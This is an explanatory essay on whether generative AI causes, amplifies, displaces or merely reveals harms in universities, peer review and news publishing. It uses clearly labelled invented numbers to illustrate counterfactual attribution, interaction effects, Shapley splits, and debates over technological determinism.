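# Separating harms caused by AI from harms it reveals in institutions

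## What it means for AI to cause, worsen or reveal a harm

Generative AI is software that produces text, images and other material on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, students have used such software to write assignments, scientists to write papers and reviews, and websites to write news. Many people blame it for damage to universities, journals and the press. Others say the damage was already there and AI only exposed it. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "AI exposed it" means. The phrase can mean two things, and one of them could be true even if AI did most of the harm.

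A 2026 exchange over the value of a university degree depends on this ambiguity. In *The Death of the University Degree*, the education writer Carl Hendrick (2026) argued that a degree finished in 2026 no longer measures what one finished in 2016 did, because students can now hand in work without doing the learning it used to require. He opened with Princeton University, where students had sat exams unsupervised since 1893 under a signed pledge. On 11 May 2026, the faculty voted to put a supervisor in every in-class exam so that outside help is hard to use.

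A teacher at Sarah Lawrence College replied to Hendrick in RealClearEducation's *AI Didn’t Break the University. It Revealed What Was Already Broken*, agreeing that something had broken but rejecting his explanation. The teacher argued that universities had spent decades replacing personal teaching with recorded lectures, temporary staff and multiple-choice tests, and that students turned to chatbots because nobody else was answering them.

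Princeton's own reasons don't fit either account neatly. According to *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026), the proposal put to the faculty said that generative AI had made cheating easier, and that small devices had made it harder for other students to notice and report, as the Honor Code requires. WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns* adds that students feared being doxed, or having their private details published online by someone hostile, if they reported a classmate. AI did not create the weakness of relying on students to report each other. Stanford is keeping its Honor Code, although the RealClearEducation writer lists it beside Princeton as having ended its own. From 1 September 2026, Stanford allows instructors to supervise in-person exams but does not require it.

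### Baselines and counterfactuals

Governments face the same kind of question when they ask whether a policy worked. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guide to evaluation, describes an impact evaluation as a test of what changed, by how much, and how far the change can be attributed to the policy. The same questions apply to AI, but three terms need to be defined first.

An institution here means the rules, roles and checks that govern an activity such as examining students, reviewing papers or reporting news. Princeton's honour pledge and the duty to report a cheating classmate are both parts of an institution.

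The baseline is how much of a harm there was before AI, measured in the same way as afterwards. If a university surveyed its students about cheating in 2019 and counted disciplinary cases in 2025, the survey can't serve as a baseline because the two methods measure cheating differently.

The counterfactual is what would have happened had one cause been absent and all else stayed the same. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it from comparison groups, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's definitions for evaluators. People often use the baseline instead, which is sometimes harmless, but the baseline describes the past rather than an alternative present. Between 2019 and 2025, for example, universities also went through a pandemic and moved much of their teaching online. Comparing cheating in those two years would overstate AI's effect if cheating would have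 risen anyway for those reasons, and understate it if cheating would have fallen.

### Four kinds of harm

Researchers who study AI often define harm in a way that assumes the AI system caused it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), for example, uses a definition from earlier work, "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". Four narrower terms do not assume that the system caused the harm.

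A harm is new if it did not exist before AI. For example, a student who wrote every word of an essay can now be accused of using a chatbot because detection software misclassified the writing.

An amplified harm is one that existed before AI and that AI has increased. For example, a website that used to copy a few of its rivals' news stories a day can publish hundreds by using a chatbot to reword them.

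A harm is displaced when AI replaces an older way of causing it and the total amount of harm stays about the same, as when a student who would have paid a ghostwriter uses a chatbot instead.

AI reveals a harm when it makes an existing harm visible without changing how often it happens. For example, a journal that runs AI image-checking software over its archive may find faked pictures in papers from 2012.

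Some invented numbers make the differences easier to see. Suppose that 100 students each hand in an essay.

| Kind of harm | Before AI | With AI | Same year, no AI | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New (false accusations of chatbot use) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Amplified (essays the student did not write) | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Displaced (essays the student did not write) | 10, all from ghostwriters | 10, all from chatbots | 10 | 0 |
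| Revealed (essays the student did not write) | 10, of which the university catches 2 | 10, of which the university catches 8 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, officially recorded cheating rises fourfold although students behave exactly as before. Perhaps teachers worried about chatbots have started questioning students about their essays, and are also catching the ghostwritten ones. This is a detection effect, a change in recorded cases caused by looking harder or measuring differently.

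Real cases mix these kinds of harm. In the amplified row, chatbots might have written all 30 dishonest essays, but 10 of those students would have bought an essay anyway. AI then added 20 dishonest essays and replaced 10 bought ones, so counting all 30 as damage from AI overstates it by half. Whether a harm counts as new also depends on how broadly one describes it. False accusations of chatbot use began with chatbots, but teachers wrongly accused students of cheating long before that.

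Some harm comes from an institution's response to AI. Michael Genovese (2026), in *The Cures for AI Are Killing Us*, objects to the move away from take-home essays. He imagines an admissions committee in 2030 reading writing samples in which applicants fail to sustain an argument beyond a few pages, because they have only ever written short pieces. Universities would have chosen that outcome, but they would not have chosen it without AI, so AI is still one of its causes by the counterfactual test.

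### A revealed harm and a revealed weakness

A revealed weakness is an institutional flaw that predates AI and did little damage until AI exploited it. The term sounds similar to "revealed harm", but AI has added nothing to a revealed harm, whereas it may have caused nearly all the damage from a revealed weakness.

In another invented example, 2 of 100 essays were dishonest before AI and 40 are dishonest now, and the number would have stayed at 2 without AI. AI revealed a flaw that hasn't changed, which is that nobody watches students write, but it also caused 38 of the 40 dishonest essays. Supervision might have prevented the same 38 cases, so dividing the blame between AI and the lack of supervision requires a separate calculation.

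Safety researchers have long distinguished hazards from the weaknesses that let them cause harm. In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* summarises for medicine, a series of barriers, each with holes, stands between a hazard and a patient. The hazard causes harm when the holes happen to line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* separates the model's latent failures, such as bad management decisions or faulty design, from the active errors of frontline workers. A latent failure can exist in an organisation for years without hurting anyone. Finding one after an accident explains how the hazard got through, but does not show that there was no hazard.

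A flaw can be older than the damage it does. People who say "AI only revealed it" overlook this distinction. They usually point out, correctly, that the flaw is older than ChatGPT and, often correctly, that AI drew attention to it. They then conclude that AI did not do the damage, which follows only if the damage is as old as the flaw.

The slide is easiest to see where a writer gives evidence against their own conclusion. The RealClearEducation essay denies that AI caused the crisis, but its opening paragraph cites a fall in students' supervised performance since ChatGPT's release. A 2026 article in EDUCAUSE Review, a magazine about technology in higher education, says that "AI has not broken assessment", but its next sentence says that an essay "no longer" reveals anything reliable about what a student knows, which implies that it once did. Earlier writing shows the same pattern. Danny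 Kingsley (2023), in *Generative AI*, called ChatGPT a mirror held up to flaws in research publishing, but also quoted the view that it "enables this problem to exist at a much larger scale", which describes an amplified harm.

In *GenAI is not breaking academia. It highlights what was already broken* (governance across borders, 2026), Leonhard Dobusch writes about research funding and publishing. He argues that AI does the most harm where academic arrangements were already bad, because it removes the last friction that had kept them bearable. His argument is more careful than his title, since it treats AI as a cause of harm as well as something that reveals existing weaknesses.

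One version of the slogan would be literally true. If students were already learning little and universities were certifying them anyway, then the missing learning is a revealed harm, and the chatbot only made it more visible. Fulufhelo Nemavhola (2026), in *AI didn't break university assessments*, comes close to saying so when he describes "assessment theatre" that rewarded the appearance of learning. Hendrick holds the contrary view, that coursework gave a signal "noisy at the margins but generally sound". The two sides disagree on a factual question about the baseline, how well coursework measured learning before November 2022, which evidence about chatbots cannot settle.

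Other essays use "revealed" even more loosely. *The Higher Ed Crisis Isn't New* lists grade inflation, reliance on insecure teaching staff and student debt, which official bodies and researchers had already documented. AI did not bring these failings to light, though it may have given people a new reason to care about them. Eliza Filby gives more direct testimony in *AI isn't undermining university, it's exposing it*. She recalls students submitting downloaded essays over a decade ago, and being asked to quietly pass a fee-paying student who had plainly not written the paper. Her account shows that dishonest coursework is not a new harm, but it does not establish whether AI has made it more common.

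Those who blame AI can wrongly infer that the institution was sound because AI increased the damage. The better writers among them avoid this mistake. Hendrick accepts that the incentive to cheat existed before AI, but says that AI cut the effort to almost nothing. Despite the title of *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*, Victor Kumar (2026) also blames professors who cling to outdated assessments and administrators who fail to act.

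### How coursework, peer review and news finance work

Universities use unsupervised coursework to certify learning mainly because long assignments exercise abilities that a short exam cannot, such as sustaining an argument over many pages, and because they take little staff time to run. In an example from EDUCAUSE Review, a professor with 200 students cannot give each a ten-minute oral exam, because the exams would take more than 33 hours. Coursework is trustworthy evidence of learning only if finishing it usually requires learning the material. Hendrick explains this with the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which employers can infer ability from a degree because earning one takes more effort for people who lack the ability. Students could always avoid the work through copying, plagiarism or paid ghostwriting, but each took some effort or money and carried some risk of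 discovery. An article from the AAUP, the American Association of University Professors, adds that most older ways of cheating still took some mental work, since even a student pasting together search results had to look at them.

Journals use peer review to filter research papers before publishing them. An editor checks each paper first, then sends it to a few specialists, who judge whether the methods and conclusions hold up. They recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides. Reviewers normally work unpaid and seldom repeat the research, so they largely trust that the data are real and that the cited works exist. *AI Isn't Breaking Peer Review* describes the older strains on this system: overworked senior scientists who pass reviews to uncredited juniors, and rivals who delay a competitor's paper. Demand for publication is also strong because universities judge researchers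 by their published articles, which Kingsley considers the driver of almost all questionable research practice. The effort of writing a paper used to limit the number of submissions. When that effort falls, submissions can rise, but the number of willing reviewers has no comparable reason to grow.

News publishers earn money from subscriptions and advertising. A free site's revenue is roughly its number of visits, times the advertisements per visit, times the price of each. With a million visits a month, five advertisements per visit and a price of $4 per thousand advertisements, that comes to $20,000 a month, and losing 30 per cent of visits costs the publisher $6,000. Many visits come from search engines, which publishers do not control. When a search engine or chatbot answers a question directly, some readers never click through to the article that supplied the answer, so the publisher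 earns nothing from their use of reporting it paid for. Dependence on search engines is an old weakness, and newspapers had also been losing advertising to online platforms for many years before ChatGPT. A struggling paper's revenue would therefore probably have fallen without AI, and only a steeper fall could be evidence of harm caused by AI.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Theory clarifies what "cause" means when several conditions act together, and the history of earlier media shows how past alarms turned out. Surveys and official records can supply baselines if the counting method stays the same. Experiments give the cleanest counterfactual because they assign AI use at random, but they tend to be small and short. Comparisons before and after ChatGPT cover real institutions, though UK government guidance on impact evaluation rates them as weak when they lack a comparison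 group. Difference-in-differences partly addresses this by subtracting the change in a less exposed group from the change in a more exposed one. Audits apply the same check to papers from different years. Collected cases show that a harm can happen and how, but they give little evidence of how common it is. They also miss harms that exist only in aggregate, which *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) classes as systemic. *Beyond the Benefits* (2025), a review of AI's harms in computing education, warns that some harms may look prominent in the literature only because researchers have studied them more.

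## Dividing responsibility between causes that act together

If removing chatbots would have prevented 38 dishonest essays, and supervising the students would have prevented the same 38, then by the ordinary test for a cause, AI caused 38 dishonest essays and so did the lack of supervision. These counts add up to 76, although the class handed in only 40 essays, because a harm that needs two causes at once is counted under both.

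That test is the counterfactual one, and *Counterfactuals and Causation* (Collins, Hall and Paul) reports that many philosophers build their accounts of causation on it. Courts use nearly the same test, called "but for" causation. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) applies it to disease, counting something as a cause of a case of illness if, with other conditions fixed, the case would not have happened without it or would have happened later. An old flaw and a new technology can both pass this test for the same harm.

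### Shares that add up to more than 100 per cent

Epidemiologists study disease in whole populations, so they need a version of the test that works on rates. The attributable fraction is the share of a harm that would disappear without one of its causes:

(R1 − R0) / R1

R1 is the rate of harm with the cause and R0 is the rate without it.

Fabricated references (citations of works that do not exist) are one example. The rates below are invented, since real ones have to come from audits of published papers. "Strong checks" means a journal's staff look up citations before publication, and "weak checks" means they rarely do.

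| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong checks | 1 | 5 |
| Weak checks | 4 | 50 |

A journal with weak checks publishes 50 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in a world with AI. Without AI it would publish 4, so the fraction attributable to AI is (50 − 4)/50, or 92 per cent. With AI but strong checks it would publish 5, so the fraction attributable to weak checks is (50 − 5)/50, or 90 per cent. The two fractions sum to 182 per cent.

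Both shares are correct, because most of the 50 references needed both causes and so count towards both. Rothman and Greenland get the same result from hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Per 100,000 people a year, there is 1 case among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. In the last group, smoking accounts for 75 per cent of cases and alcohol for 67 per cent. These shares add up to 142 per cent, and with more causes the total has no upper limit.

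When causes act together, the share of harm attributed to one does not limit the share attributable to another. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that far less than 40 per cent remained. Rothman and Greenland call that objection fallacious because it assumes that each case has a single cause. Similarly, even if Kingsley is right to blame the pressure to publish for nearly all questionable research practice, AI could also be responsible for a large share, because the same fabricated reference can depend on both.

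The shares also change once somebody acts on one of the causes. Removing AI and strengthening checks together would prevent 49 of the 50 references. A journal that has already strengthened its checks publishes 5, and removing AI would prevent 4 of those. The 92 per cent figure applies to a journal whose checks stay weak.

### Measuring the interaction

The overlap between the two shares is the interaction, the part of a harm that occurs only when both causes are present. With neither cause, a journal publishes 1 fabricated reference. AI alone adds 4 (from 1 to 5), and weak checks alone add 3 (from 1 to 4). If the two effects added up, a journal with both causes would publish 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. It publishes 50, so the interaction is 42.

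The total is 182 per cent because the 42 references that need both causes are counted twice. Removing AI prevents those 42 and the 4 that AI produces alone, or 46 in all. Strengthening checks prevents the same 42 and 3 others, or 45 in all.

Such a large interaction could arise because false citations get published in large numbers only when many are submitted to journals that don't check. Before chatbots, few authors invented citations, so a journal that never looked them up missed few false ones. Chatbots can produce many plausible false citations, but a journal that looks citations up will catch most of them.

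Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, do the same subtraction for lung cancer in an illustrative group of people exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke. The separate effects and the background risk would produce 14 cases per 1,000 people, but the group has 35, so 21 come from the combination. They caution that this is a net figure, because some people might fall ill from either exposure alone, and the calculation subtracts them from those who need both. In the invented example, weak checks alone add only 3 fabricated references, so at most 3 can be references that either cause alone would have produced. The number that needed both therefore lies between 42 and 45, provided that neither cause ever prevents a fabricated reference.

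Causes combined in this way in institutions before AI. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes engineering degrees in which each course is a prerequisite for the next. A teachers' strike delays all students for a while, but under a rigid curriculum some can't make up the lost time and drop out for good. A more flexible degree might have let them catch up after the same strike.

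An interaction also means that the size of AI's effect is not fixed. Rothman and Greenland point out that a factor's effect in a population depends on the prevalence of the causes it interacts with. If 20 per cent of journals had weak checks, for example, AI would add an average of 12.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. If 80 per cent did, the same software would add 37.6. A finding about how much harm AI does in one country's journals, or one university's courses, may therefore not apply to another's.

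### Splitting the interaction

Sometimes people want shares that add up to the whole, for instance to divide the cost of repairing the damage. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and it works for causes too. An analyst adds the causes one at a time, records how much each increases the harm, and repeats this for every possible order. Each cause's share is its average increase across all the orders.

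| Order | AI adds | Weak checks add |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then weak checks | 4 | 45 |
| Weak checks first, then AI | 46 | 3 |
| Average | 25 | 24 |

The Shapley split assigns each cause the references it adds alone plus half of those added by the interaction. This attributes 25 references to AI (4 + 21) and 24 to weak checks (3 + 21). The remaining 1 of the 50 happens anyway.

Halving the interaction is a convention of fairness that treats both orders as equally good, and nothing in the four rates justifies it. People who agree about every number in the table might still divide the interaction differently. One person could reasonably follow the order of history, in which journals had weak checks long before chatbots existed, and attribute 46 to AI. Another, who thinks that journals owe their readers a check on every citation, could attribute the whole interaction of 42 to the journals,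 which leaves AI with 4.

The split also depends on how one lists the causes. Suppose we count weak checks as two failings, one by editors and one by reviewers, and that either group could have caught the references by doing its job. The interaction now needs three causes, so each gets a third of the 42, and AI's share falls from 25 to 18, even though the journal publishes the same papers. An advocate for AI companies could shrink AI's share further by naming more institutional failings, and an advocate for journals could raise it by listing chatbots and search tools separately.

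A deeper objection comes from genetics. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974, argues that when causes interact, it is impossible to say how much of the result is due to each. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, it is fair to compare their work by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

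Lewontin separates the problem of dividing responsibility between causes that act together from the easier one of telling alternative causes apart. An investigator might be able to find out whether a chatbot or a careless author made up a particular citation, since these are alternatives. But if the chatbot made it up and nobody checked it, both causes acted together to get the citation into print, as mortar and bricks together make a wall.

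Geneticists had tried to avoid the difficulty by asking how much of the variation in a population is associated with each cause. Lewontin replied that the answer describes only the population studied. If every journal in a sample has equally weak checks, then checks explain none of the variation between papers in the sample, however much harm they let through. Lewontin thought geneticists should instead study the "norm of reaction", a table of the outcome for each combination of causes. The four invented rates are such a table, and they contain more information than any division of responsibility calculated from them. Removing AI prevents 46 references where checks are weak and 4 where they are strong. The Shapley figure of 25 is the average of the two and is wrong for both cases, so it can help to divide a bill but is a poor guide to what a reform would achieve.

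### One cause among several

Whatever AI's share of a particular harm, people still want to know what it means to say that AI caused it when other things also had to be in place. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) discusses a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house without inflammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. Something else could also have started a fire, such as somebody knocking over an oil stove. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an Insufficient but Necessary part of a combination that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient for the result. In symbols, the fire happens if and only if (A and X) or Y, where A is the short circuit, X is everything else it needs, and Y is every other way for the fire to start.

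For a fabricated reference, the combination might be a chatbot inventing a citation, the author pasting it in unread, and nobody at the journal looking it up. Each of these is an INUS condition. The missing check counts as a cause in the same way as the missing sprinkler, so "AI caused it" and "weak checks caused it" can both be true of one reference. Rothman and Greenland draw the combination as a pie whose slices are "component causes". Removing any slice prevents every case that depends on that pie, so a reformer can prevent some of a harm without knowing all its causes.

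Mackie's account also explains how AI can cause many individual harms without adding to the total, by displacing other causes. When a student who would otherwise have hired a ghostwriter uses a chatbot, the chatbot is a cause of the dishonest essay because it completes one set of conditions sufficient to produce it, while the set that includes the ghostwriter is never completed.

The answer also depends on which cases are being compared. Mackie observes that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question. It could mean what separates people who catch influenza from people in general who do not, or why only some of those exposed to the virus fall ill. He calls the range of cases under comparison the "causal field". In an example from Rothman and Greenland, chickens develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds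 sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible breed and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, attributes the trait to diet.

In disputes about AI, the two sides often make different comparisons. Someone who follows a weakly checked journal from 2019 to 2025 sees the invented rate climb from 4 to 50 and blames AI, because only AI has changed. Another person compares two journals in 2025, finds rates of 5 and 50, and blames weak checks, because both journals face AI. Similarly, Hendrick compares degrees from 2016 and 2026, while the Sarah Lawrence teacher who answered him is more interested in the difference between personal and mass teaching. Both sides could be right about their own comparisons, and they contradict each other only if one denies that the other's factor is a cause.

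### Triggers and standing conditions

Many writers who say that AI "only revealed" a problem seem to have a different contrast in mind, between the event that set off the damage and the arrangements that made it possible. The philosopher Fred Dretske called these triggering and structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the difference with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The trigger is the heat, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the owner wired it that way to cool the house or let the dog out. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer on which moving the mouse triggers the cursor to move,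 while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

The two explanations don't compete. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) says that a structuring cause brings about an effect by causing a condition that the effect needs. Calling AI "merely the trigger" therefore doesn't reduce its role, just as the garage door still needed the heat to open.

AI can be the trigger or a background condition, depending on whether the thing being explained is a trend or a single case. Chatbots can reasonably be said to have triggered damage since 2022 that older arrangements had made possible. But when a single reference is fabricated, the trigger is an author's request to a chatbot. The chatbot's existence is by then a background condition, along with unpaid reviewing and the habit of judging researchers by their publications.

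The latent failures, or latent conditions, in James Reason's Swiss cheese model are structuring causes of a kind. They leave gaps in an organisation's defences and create working conditions, such as time pressure and understaffing, that provoke mistakes by frontline staff. Pressure to publish could do both. It encourages authors to paste in citations they have not read and sends reviewers more manuscripts than they can check properly. The invented table leaves out this kind of shared cause because it treats the use of AI and the weakness of checks as independent. A university that stopped counting publications might reduce both.

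### Why people blame the newest factor

Many conditions contribute to a harm, but people usually name only one as the cause. Rothman and Greenland compare this to how people think about a light switch. The wiring, the bulb and the power supply are all necessary, but they are already in place, so the switch looks like the only cause until the bulb burns out.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people pick out as causes deliberate human acts and departures from the normal course of things. People don't normally say that oxygen caused a house fire, because oxygen is always present in a house. But in a factory that keeps oxygen out of part of its process, an oxygen leak would be the obvious cause of a fire.

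Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser later tested how rules influence such judgements. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, though both groups regularly do. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had, although the only difference between their actions was that the professor's broke the rule.

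Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, explain results of this kind using the counterfactual test. People judge causes by imagining how things might have gone otherwise, but they don't consider every alternative. Norms influence which alternatives seem relevant, so people readily imagine the professor leaving the pen alone but seldom imagine the assistant doing so. Icard and colleagues (2017) distinguish statistical norms from prescriptive ones. A sunny winter in Oregon breaks a statistical norm, because winters there are usually cloudy, but it doesn't break a prescriptive norm, which is a rule about how things ought to be.

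AI tends to stand out on both counts. It is new, and students and authors often use it against the rules, while weak checks have been normal for decades. Most people who work in a university remember it before ChatGPT and can easily imagine it without the tool, but few have ever seen a journal that looks up every citation. If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, people will tend to call AI "the cause" even where the two attributable fractions are as close as 92 and 90 per cent. This extrapolates from experiments about small incidents, such as one involving pens, but it fits how the public argument has gone.

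The strength of the bias depends on an unsettled question about how people judge causes. *Two types of typicality* (2012) reports experiments that went against the consensus view of how statistical abnormality affects causal judgement. Its results favour a "responsibility view", on which people who say that someone caused an outcome largely mean that the person is responsible for it. If that view is right, AI's novelty may add little to the blame it receives, while a ban on using it may add a lot. People would then blame AI less where a teacher has permitted it. They might also blame the institution more where they think it had a duty to check, as many readers think journals do.

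The bias could also reverse over time. Once chatbots seem as ordinary as search engines, people may see a fabricated reference as a failure of editing. They would then blame the journal instead of the AI, even though none of the four rates had changed.

### The same argument about weather disasters

Climate researchers have had a similar dispute. To judge how far climate change is responsible for a heatwave or a downpour, they use models to estimate how likely such an event is with and without human greenhouse gas emissions. If emissions have made a heatwave four times as likely, the attributable fraction is (4 − 1)/4, or 75 per cent, by the same formula as for fabricated references. But this fraction applies only to the risk of the heatwave. The number of deaths also depends on people's housing, their health and whether anyone warns them.

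Friederike Otto, a physicist who helped found this field, is among those who insist on the difference. In an AFP interview published by the Oman Observer as *Don't just blame climate change for weather disasters* (2022), she said that warming alone could not explain the rising toll of heatwaves and hurricanes. In *Stop blaming the climate for disasters* (2022), Emmanuel Raju, Emily Boyd and Otto argued that a hazard becomes a disaster when it meets vulnerable people, and that blaming the climate or nature lets those who created the vulnerability avoid responsibility.

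From July 2019 to June 2021, southern Madagascar had so little rain that scientists would expect such a drought only about once in 135 years. Many people went hungry, and some news coverage blamed climate change. Harrington and colleagues found that climate change had not significantly raised the chance of the drought. Poverty, bad roads that kept aid out and pandemic restrictions that cost people their wages did much to turn the lack of rain into a disaster. By contrast, the 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan would have been extremely rare without climate change, though vulnerability still affected who suffered from it.

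*Natural hazards and climate change are not drivers of disasters* goes further than Otto, arguing that hazards trigger disasters, while vulnerability and exposure drive them. Like the claim that AI has only revealed what was broken, this understates how much harm the trigger adds. If heavier rain doubles a town's losses while its flood defences stay the same, the heavier rain accounts for half of the losses by the counterfactual test, even if we call the defences the driver. Raju, Boyd and Otto avoid this mistake because they hold people responsible for both the vulnerability and part of the hazard.

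The comparison suggests measuring hazard and damage separately for AI as well. With invented citations, the hazard could be measured by how often a chatbot produces them, and the damage by how many are published. The parties involved also have an interest in who gets blamed. A government that neglected its flood defences benefits if the climate is blamed, while an oil company would rather blame the defences. Universities and journals have a similar reason to blame AI, as AI companies do to blame universities and journals.

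The comparison with a storm and a sea wall is imperfect because people can seek out weak institutions. A student can choose the course that nobody supervises, and someone selling fake papers can send them to the journal that checks least. If one journal strengthens its checks, some of the papers it would have published may appear in another. The 90 per cent reduction in the invented example might then hold for that journal but be much smaller for research publishing as a whole.

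## Does technology drive institutions, or do institutions shape technology?

Treating AI and weak checks as separate causes ignores how each might influence the other. Journals could relax their checks because AI tools seem able to do the checking, and the pressure to publish could create a market for software that writes papers. Historians and sociologists have argued about links like these for decades. Technological determinism is the view that technology changes society by its own logic. Social shaping is the view that social choices and interests determine how a technology develops and what it does. A determinist would expect chatbots to affect every university in much the same way, while someone who believes in social shaping would expect the effects to depend on what students, universities and AI companies want from chatbots.

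### The stirrup, the plough and the mill

The historian Lynn White gave determinism one of its best-known examples in his 1962 book *Medieval Technology and Social Change*. Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* sets out White's reasoning. Stirrups brace a rider, so he can strike much harder with a lance. White believed that Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks, realised this in the 730s and switched his army from mostly foot soldiers to mostly cavalry. In his account, Martel granted estates to his warriors in return for military service because warhorses need land, and the arrangement grew into feudalism.

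In a 1963 review written with Rodney Hilton, Peter Sawyer objected that stirrups made new ways of fighting possible but not inevitable. In 1970, Bernard Bachrach and D. A. Bullough published evidence from medieval sources that discredited most of White's supporting evidence. The Anglo-Saxons, for example, knew of stirrups but did not use them at the Battle of Hastings, so having stirrups was not enough to produce cavalry. Stirrups were not necessary either. Peter Connolly rebuilt Roman saddles from archaeological finds, and the historian Ann Hyland tried one on her own horse. Its four horns held a rider firmly enough to thrust with a heavy lance. Even so, Hemming found a 2021 textbook that tells a story very close to White's.

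White's claim about the heavy plough has held up better. He argued that farmers needed it to make proper use of northern Europe's fertile clay soils. Hilton criticised this account too, and MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) describes the criticism as effective. But Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard (2016), in *The heavy plow and the agricultural revolution in Medieval Europe*, tested the claim using difference-in-differences. Their exposed group was Danish counties with more clay soil, which had more to gain from the plough. After the plough spread, around AD 1000, these counties became more urban than the others, and European regions showed a similar pattern. If the counties would otherwise have developed alike, the plough did change society, but most strongly where the soil suited it.

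In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) examined Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. He thought that technology develops in a roughly fixed order. Different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and nobody experimented with electricity in 1500. Building a steam engine required some knowledge of steam and an industry that could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

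Heilbroner asked how machines could impose a social order. Craftsmen with hand-mills could work at home and vary their hours, whereas a steam-mill needed workers at one site, on the machine's schedule, with managers to coordinate them. But he also gave counterexamples. The Soviet Union used much the same technology as older capitalist countries without having capitalists, so he thought Marx should have written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". Interchangeable parts failed in France and England but succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. Heilbroner settled on a "soft determinism", in which technology strongly influences how people organise production but leaves much of politics undetermined. Factories that ran the same machines with very different workforces and forms of supervision would be evidence against this view.

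He also thought determinism was a problem specific to a period when markets drive technical change and public control of it is still rudimentary. On this account, technology seems like an outside force partly because few institutions exist to steer it.

Marx's remark that the hand-mill produced feudal society may have cause and effect reversed. MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine*, cites the historian Marc Bloch's evidence that feudal lords, already in power, tried to suppress hand-mills because central water mills made it easier to extract dues from the peasants.

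### How social groups choose a design

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) developed a method for studying such choices and illustrated it with the bicycle. Young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as a daring machine, while many other people considered it dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call this variation in how groups see the same object "interpretative flexibility". The disagreement ends in "closure" when the relevant groups consider the problem solved.

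Closure can come about because a technology solves a different problem from the one it was meant to solve. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, describes how Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it. Sport cyclists didn't mind vibration, but the tyre won them over because it made bicycles faster.

Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman's 1985 collection *The Social Shaping of Technology* pays more attention to money and power. In one chapter, Ruth Schwartz Cowan asks why American kitchens have humming electric refrigerators instead of gas ones, which need no motor. The gas models worked, but General Electric and other large companies had far more money to develop and sell electric ones. *The Social Construction of Technology* also recommends adding ideas from political economy to Pinch and Bijker's method.

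The reasons a design won do not explain its later effects. AI companies chose to make chatbots that write fluent prose, but universities that had no say in that choice still have to deal with the essays students produce with them. The choice of design may also sometimes matter little. *technological inevitability* (2008) rejects determinism partly because some technologies, such as the Betamax video recorder, failed to develop fully. But Betamax lost to VHS, which did the same job, so households got video recorders anyway. If countries with very different rules and interest groups all ended up with the same technology and the same social effects, the view that institutions shape technology would look much less convincing.

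### Politics, momentum and competition

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a design can settle a social question long after its designer has gone. His example came from Robert Caro's biography of the New York planner Robert Moses. Moses supposedly built low bridges over the parkways to Long Island so that buses could not pass, which kept poor and Black people away from the beaches. Bernward Joerges replied in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the rules already banned buses from parkways and that other roads led to the beach. If so, the institution's rules excluded people, and the low bridges added little to that exclusion.

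Winner also claimed, independently of the bridges example, that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. He gave the atomic bomb as an example because it needs a strict chain of command. If a country kept such weapons safely for decades without that chain of command, it would be evidence against his claim.

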